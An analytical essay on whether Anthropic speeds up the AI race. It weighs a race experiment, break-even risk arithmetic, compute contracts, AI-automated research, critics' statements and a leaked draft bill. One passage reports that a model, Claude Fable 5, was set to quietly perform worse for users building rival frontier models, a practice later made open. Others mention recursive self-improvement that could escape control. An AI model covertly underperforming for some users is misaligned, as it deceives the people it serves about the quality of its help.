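Companies may not behave like the calculating teams in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race online. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. When the two players chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. When they chose alike, each earned 2 points if both were unsafe and 1 if both were safe. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

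The winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a game of average length, two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose unsafe would average 61 points each if the maximum was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

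The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. A player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe choices either. So they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that the 338 players made after the first round.

The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The result in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe development, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers' analysis didn't account for how each player had started. After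 a round in which a player had chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

Every game had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show what effect a third would have. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt people who had no part in the decision. The imitation is still interesting because players copied safe choices as well as risky ones. They were more likely to play safe if their opponent had just done so. Amodei expects a good example to spread in much this way, and his critics expect a bad one to do the same.

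### A break-even calculation

Whether a careful entrant does more good than harm depends on how often it wins, how much safer it is and what it does to everybody else. Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without the entrant. With it, the entrant has a 30 percent chance of building the decisive system, at a risk of 12 percent, and otherwise a rival builds it at a risk of 20 percent. The overall risk is

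0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 20% = 17.6%.

The entrant has lowered the risk by 2.4 points. Joining helps only if the faster race, which leaves everyone less time to prepare, adds less risk than that.

| Entrant's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if a rival wins | Points that a faster race may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 12% | 20% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 18% | 20% | 0.6 |
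| 30% | 12% | 18% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 12% | 22% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 12% | 24% | None: joining already adds 0.4 |

A small change in the rivals' conduct has a large effect because they still usually win in most rows. If the entrant's example lowers their risk to 18 percent, the allowance rises by more than half. But if competition raises their risk to 24 percent, the entrant has done harm even without counting the lost time.

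The table also contains an argument for trying to lead. A company with a 60 percent chance of winning could raise its rivals' risk to 24 percent and still lower the total risk by 3.2 points, more than in the first row. But this reduction depends on its own risk staying at 12 percent while it competes that hard.

The allowance also depends on which rival's chance of winning the entrant takes. Suppose the 20 percent risk was an average across two equally likely winners, a careful one at 12 percent and a careless one at 28. If the entrant takes its whole 30 percent chance from the careful rival, the total risk is still 20 percent and there is no allowance. If the entrant takes it from the careless rival, the allowance is 4.8 points. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company has since hired people such as Leike who had been trying to make OpenAI safer, so Anthropic probably gained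 some of its carefulness by drawing it away from OpenAI.

Converting the allowance into time requires another guess, about how much risk each month of lost preparation adds. If it adds 0.4 points, an entrant with 2.4 points to spare can bring powerful AI forward by up to six months. If it adds a whole point, the limit is a little over ten weeks.

### From near the frontier to pole position

Anthropic once aimed to stay close to the leaders without speeding them up. By June 2026 it had "pole position" ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Axios attributed this largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion to expand. In the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent and the company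 struggled against OpenAI.

Amodei defended the change in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. That is a reason to be among the leaders but not obviously a reason to be first, and Anthropic's remark that nobody can do safety from second place went further than his argument.

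The plans Anthropic presents to investors are more openly competitive. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down unless the industry does. It has since delayed a training run unilaterally, so that second conclusion was a little too harsh.

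### Computing power

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These include a promise in April to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to the website inter.capital. Broadcom is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic also rents the Colossus clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

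Under its SpaceX contract, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year to the owner of xAI, a direct rival. The contract could still slow xAI for a while, because xAI can't train its own models on machines that Anthropic is using. When the supply of chips is fixed, a careful company that rents them keeps them from somebody else. Over several years, though, supply can grow, and ordering capacity that doesn't exist yet helps to get it built. Some of that capacity would have been built anyway for other customers, but a buyer this large gives chip makers and power companies a reason to expand sooner, and what they build will outlast Anthropic's contracts.

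### How much of the research Claude does

On 17 September, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic disclosed that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

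Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On a regular test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, Claude's result rose from about 3 times faster in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

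METR's outside estimate is better evidence than the amount of code written, because more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Over a year, working at 1.4 times the earlier pace yields about five extra months of progress, and working at twice the pace yields twelve.

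Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

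Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still collecting this evidence. He could reply that he called for a slowdown because of the acceleration. Automated research can also help with safety. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, two researchers spent a week working on how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Teams of Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

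### What rivals take from a leader

A leading company can also speed up the others by showing them what works. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February 2025. OpenAI and Google released similar command-line tools in April and June. Both already had coding products in development, so Anthropic may have sped them up by only a few months. But these tools now do much of the work of AI research, so a few months matter more than they would for a chatbot.

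Rivals can copy a model more directly by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude on a large scale. The better Claude is, the more they can learn from it, so a careful leader may help less cautious competitors improve. The near match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos doesn't show how much distillation has happened, because a capable Chinese team could have reached that level largely by itself. Without Claude, the copiers could still have learned from OpenAI's models.

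### Speed that would have come anyway, and delays

Much of the pressure on AI companies doesn't depend on Anthropic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how American politicians came to see AI as a contest with China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, and Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. Google and OpenAI would be spending heavily even if Anthropic had never existed. Kaplan shows pretraining loss falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

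Still, the companies have some influence over that contest. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who say they must hurry because of China could help bring about the race they fear. Amodei used a version of the argument for hurrying when he wrote that abstaining would leave AI to authoritarian powers.

Anthropic's delays are evidence against the claim that another careful competitor speeds up the race, but they didn't all slow the same thing. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, and from anyone who wanted to distil it, for about four months, but its own researchers could still use it. In March, during that period, the company polled 130 of them, and the median answer was that Mythos let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.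 The restriction protected the public from a dangerous tool, but that tool was still speeding up work on its successors. The postponed training run does delay the next model.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve much less than a joint one. That is probably true today, and it also limits how much Anthropic can now be speeding up the race. If rivals are three months behind, removing the company now would set the frontier back by about three months at most. In the break-even example, at 0.4 points a month, those three months would use up 1.2 of the 2.4 points. At one point a month, they would use up 3 points, which is more than the whole allowance.

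This leaves out however much Anthropic has sped up its rivals since 2021 by releasing products they copied, ordering chips and helping to convince investors. Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be larger than the lead.

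## Does taking part lend legitimacy and change the participants?

Even if it builds nothing, a company can speed up a race by making it look respectable. When a company known for its caution joins, investors may invest more readily, researchers may feel better about taking jobs in the field, and politicians may conclude that someone sensible is managing the danger. The people who join can also change. Someone who joins an AI company to restrain it may, within a few years, come to think much as the company does.

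### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI, which the company says could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the following evening.

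The list includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Soares, Irving and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

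Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, also signed. He and two other economists developed the theory that concerned shareholders usually achieve more by voting than by selling. But ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so the theory gives little encouragement to anyone buying its shares. A public statement is one of the few ways these shareholders can press for change.

The signatories are too varied for anyone to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but they agreed on a criticism, not a remedy. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Any signatory who wants AI built as fast as possible is unlikely to support that. A few signatories run AI companies and might welcome a weaker Anthropic for other reasons.

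The charge about recursive self-improvement has good support. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 investor pitch that promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and Anthropic's disclosure before its listing that Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, since the company announced the largest change and argued for it publicly. Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on whether we compare it with its rivals or with what superintelligence would require.

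Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, went further and called Anthropic the "most guilty" of all the AI companies. The best outside evidence about how fast AI is accelerating a company's research comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. No rival has published a comparable study, so this evidence can't show that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI or Google. A company that invites evaluators in gives its critics more to use against it. If critics never allow for this, other companies may decide to reveal less.

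### Recruits, money and silence

Anthropic's reputation helps it to hire. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company can offer researchers the chance to build "a machine god" along with the standing of people who care about the dangers. Zarkesh writes that he joined largely because he believed in the company's founding premise. How much this hiring adds to the race depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Recruits enlarge the field if they would otherwise have stayed out of AI companies altogether, but not if they moved from OpenAI, as Coxon did.

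The effect on investors is harder to see. Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite the statement, probably mostly because of the company's revenue.

Reputation and money may also discourage criticism. Hendrycks claims that some groups feared losing funding if they signed the statement. This is hard to check, because a group that kept quiet to protect a grant has good reason not to admit it. But the fear would be understandable. The equity that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away was worth roughly $118 billion at the share price of 20 November, and even 1 percent of that would be an enormous sum for the non-profits that work on AI safety. These groups might hold back criticism without being threatened, because they can work out who the donors are likely to be.

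### The leaked draft bill

A weak proposal can do more harm when it comes from the company with the best reputation for safety, because opponents of strict rules can then say that even Anthropic doesn't ask for more. In October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

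In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had helped to pass. But Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

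The procedure for stopping a dangerous model was also demanding. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public but, as Calvin pointed out, not the harm of leaving the model in use. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, though he preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

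Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out others, such as Amodei's newer ideas on pace. The threshold for blocking a model came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model needed a check against abuse, but accepted that the override of state law should be narrower.

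Anthropic had recent reason to worry about abuse. In June the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, and Anthropic had to shut the models down for all customers. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the episode. Officials can already stop a model without clear rules, so he would rather give them a formal power to stop it first, with a quick way to challenge the order in court. He also rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical safety, because accidents in those fields are limited, while losing control of an AI system might be impossible to undo.

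Anthropic promised to revise the draft within days. In a post on 7 December, Amodei conceded that the company should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that the draft's override of state law was too broad. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) gives his account in Chinese. Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He said it was pushing for the toughest rules that could pass, and that this had drawn criticism from both opponents of regulation and safety advocates.

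Anthropic's reputation helped it get a hearing for a weak draft bill, but also made the draft a scandal. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. The same draft from a company without that reputation would probably have attracted less anger. But the backlash depended on a leak, and without one the draft might have shaped negotiations before its critics read it.

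### Safety as a licence

Thompson, who writes about technology companies and their strategies, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere about safety and believe that nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough. Anything that strengthens Anthropic then looks to them like a gain for safety, so they can favour their own business with a clear conscience, whereas a cynical company might recognise when it was being selfish.

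One of Thompson's examples is the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic announced that the model would become less effective, without telling users, when they used it to develop competing frontier models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of its traffic and said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. It soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. Thompson concludes that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building frontier models. But concern about acceleration and concern about competitors would both have led to this rule, so it doesn't show which motive was stronger.

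A second example counts against him. Anthropic said it had to keep all data from users of its new models for 30 days to catch attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Thompson treated this rule as a business move presented as safety, because he suspected that the company would eventually train on the data as well. Zarkesh, however, counts the rule, which Anthropic later retreated from, among the safety policies that gave way to competition. If competition forced the retreat, Anthropic was losing customers because of the rule.

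Thompson's remark that every such policy "happens to be great for business" is too strong for the same reason. Anthropic's strict biological safeguards lose it sales, and postponing the training run slowed it down. His argument is more convincing about power than about revenue, because Anthropic can lose money on a precaution and still have the final say over what the precaution is.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises Anthropic's reputation on different grounds. She thinks the company has always focused on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm its products can already do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, safety has been a "veneer" that helped Anthropic market itself. Someone who ranks catastrophe first will think the company has its priorities right, but a reputation earned on one kind of danger can still lead people to assume that the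 company handles others well.

### A reason to distrust rivals

Zarkesh's letter describes how sincere people could end up obstructing the cooperation they want. He begins with Anthropic's premise that the world is safer if careful people build the most powerful AI. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromises that serve it become easier to justify. But the premise assumes that rivals are less trustworthy, so employees whose identity depends on doing good have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

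He believes the company has the same incentive, and that its "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to competitors and to China has made agreements harder to reach. Every way of limiting the pace of AI will have flaws and will suit some companies better than others, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection. Even its own leaders may not know whether they object because of a proposal's flaws or because it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

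A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a joint limit would bring a benefit of *G* if the rival kept to it and a loss of *L* if the rival cheated. A company that thinks the rival would comply with probability *q* should agree when

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 3 and *L* at 2, the company should sign if *q* is above 40 percent. If *q* is actually 50 percent but distrust lowers the company's estimate to 35 percent, it refuses. It never learns of its mistake, because nobody finds out whether the rival would have kept its word.

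Distrust is sometimes justified rather than biased. Many people at Anthropic used to work at OpenAI and watched it break its promise to give its own safety team computing power. Their low opinion of the company may be accurate, even though it is also convenient.

Events since the letter count slightly against Zarkesh. He called OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss in November "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. Anthropic published its own figures twelve days later. Accepting a limit based on those figures would be a harder test. Zarkesh says that such a limit might favour OpenAI and that loss is only a rough guide to danger. Kaplan, speaking for Anthropic, has already made a similar point about loss. The objection is sound, but Zarkesh expects Anthropic to find objections of this kind.

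### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how an organisation's policies change when it takes in people who might otherwise oppose it. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor region of the American South. To win local support, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies run much of its farm programme. The colleges and their allies protected the agency politically, and in return it came to favour better-off farmers, sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

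Selznick called this co-optation, by which he meant bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to it. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get titles and share responsibility but have no real power. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real power to people whose support it needs, often without admitting it. Neither kind requires anyone to act in bad faith.

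An AI company that hires its critics and then denies them computing power has co-opted them formally. It can say that it employs safety researchers, much as American companies in South Africa could say that they followed the Sullivan Principles. Anthropic is a different case because worried people founded and run it. In Selznick's Tennessee example, the agency that let others in was the one that changed, which suggests looking at the AI safety movement as well as at the company. The movement accepted Anthropic as one of its own and gained jobs, money and attention from policymakers in Washington. In exchange, it may have become slower to make demands that would hurt the company. Hendrycks's claim about funding describes a change of this kind.

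The comparison is loose, because a movement has no leadership that can trade away its policies, and much of this one plainly hasn't gone quiet. But it suggests that when a safety organisation depends on an AI company for money or staff, it is worth checking which demands the organisation has dropped.

### What research on self-deception supports

Two ideas from psychology seem to fit these accounts, but one has much better evidence than the other. Moral licensing is the idea that people who have just done something good, or been reminded of their virtues, feel free to behave worse. It would fit a company that is proud of its caution. In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who had written about themselves in flattering moral terms then gave less to charity. In 2014 Blanken and colleagues failed to replicate that research in three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 people. A later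 review of 91 studies found a modest average effect, but Kuper and Bott showed in 2019 that it might shrink almost to nothing after a correction for unpublished failed studies. This evidence is too weak to support conclusions about Anthropic.

The evidence is stronger that people avoid learning things that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable, a form of motivated reasoning in which they reach the conclusion they want by controlling what they consider. In a typical experiment, a player chooses between $6 and $5 without knowing which choice hurts a stranger, but can press a button to find out for free. In 2023, Vu and colleagues combined results from 6,531 participants and found that about 40 percent chose not to find out. People made generous choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Many laboratories have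 repeated such experiments, so the result is fairly dependable. But the games last a few minutes and involve small sums, and no one has run them with AI researchers deciding about their careers.

Former employees give more direct evidence, though there are few of them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that he had often seen both himself and the organisation struggle to act on their values, according to the technology site VKTR. But people who leave are not a fair sample of the staff, because someone who joined with doubts and lost them for good reasons has less cause to publish a letter about it. Some people, such as Hubinger and Marks, also stay for years and remain openly frightened.

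### What a warning from the inside is worth

Defenders of Anthropic can answer that legitimacy also makes its warnings more persuasive. Amodei wrote in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That view is more surprising from a chief executive whose company would have to obey the rules than from a campaigner.

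An AI company's warning about a danger should persuade people more if giving it hurts the company's business. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is serious, and that Anthropic would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were. If warnings hurt Anthropic's business, it might warn only 30 percent of the time when a danger wasn't serious, and hearing a warning should raise her estimate to 43 percent. But if warnings also advertise how powerful its models are, it might warn 70 percent of the time when a danger wasn't serious, and a warning should raise her estimate to only 24 percent.

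Thompson has some sympathy for people who hold the second view, because Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, then released a version with safeguards two months later. Proposing a law that would delay Anthropic's own models is better evidence of sincerity than describing how dangerous they are, but it may not be more successful. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

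Harsh criticism has also continued, which suggests Anthropic's reputation hasn't silenced its opponents. Soares published his attack on the day the shares began trading. The company still defends itself with claims its critics dispute, saying after Coxon's resignation that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But the loudest critics were already paying close attention, so their views don't show what the wider public or most members of Congress believe.

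Zarkesh's view is more mixed than the one in the statement. He doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world overall, but he credits it with setting precedents for safety and openness, publishing valuable alignment research and doing an "enormous amount" to make people aware of the risks. He also thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to improve how AI develops, if it can question some of the beliefs that got it there. Anthropic let METR in and postponed a training run, which people who had simply talked themselves into racing would not have done, so any motivated reasoning there has limits.

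### How to measure the two costs

A survey experiment could test whether Anthropic's reputation weakens support for regulation. Researchers would describe Anthropic's safety practices to a random half of the respondents, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they wanted strict laws on AI. Lower support in the first half would indicate a harm from legitimacy. The Swiss experiment on green investing found no such effect on support for climate law, so this one may well find none either. The same method could test whether legitimacy helps, by attributing the same warning to Anthropic for some people and to a university for others. Surveying legislative staff would be more useful than surveying the public, but harder to arrange.

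Measuring how participants change requires surveying them before they start. A company, or preferably an outside group that keeps the answers confidential, could ask new recruits how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether rivals would honour a joint pause, and what would make them resign. It would repeat the survey every year and include people who had turned down an offer. If trust in rivals fell by 15 points among those who joined and by 5 among those who declined, the job might account for the 10-point difference. But the two groups might also have differed from the start, or employees might have learned something true about their rivals.

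Forecasts could separate those last two possibilities. Employees would write down how likely they think OpenAI or Google is to publish certain data, delay a model or accept an auditor by a given date. After enough of these dates had passed, anyone could compare the forecasts with what happened. If employees gave such steps a 20 percent chance on average and rivals took half of them, Zarkesh would be right about the distrust. If rivals took a fifth, the employees would have been right about them.
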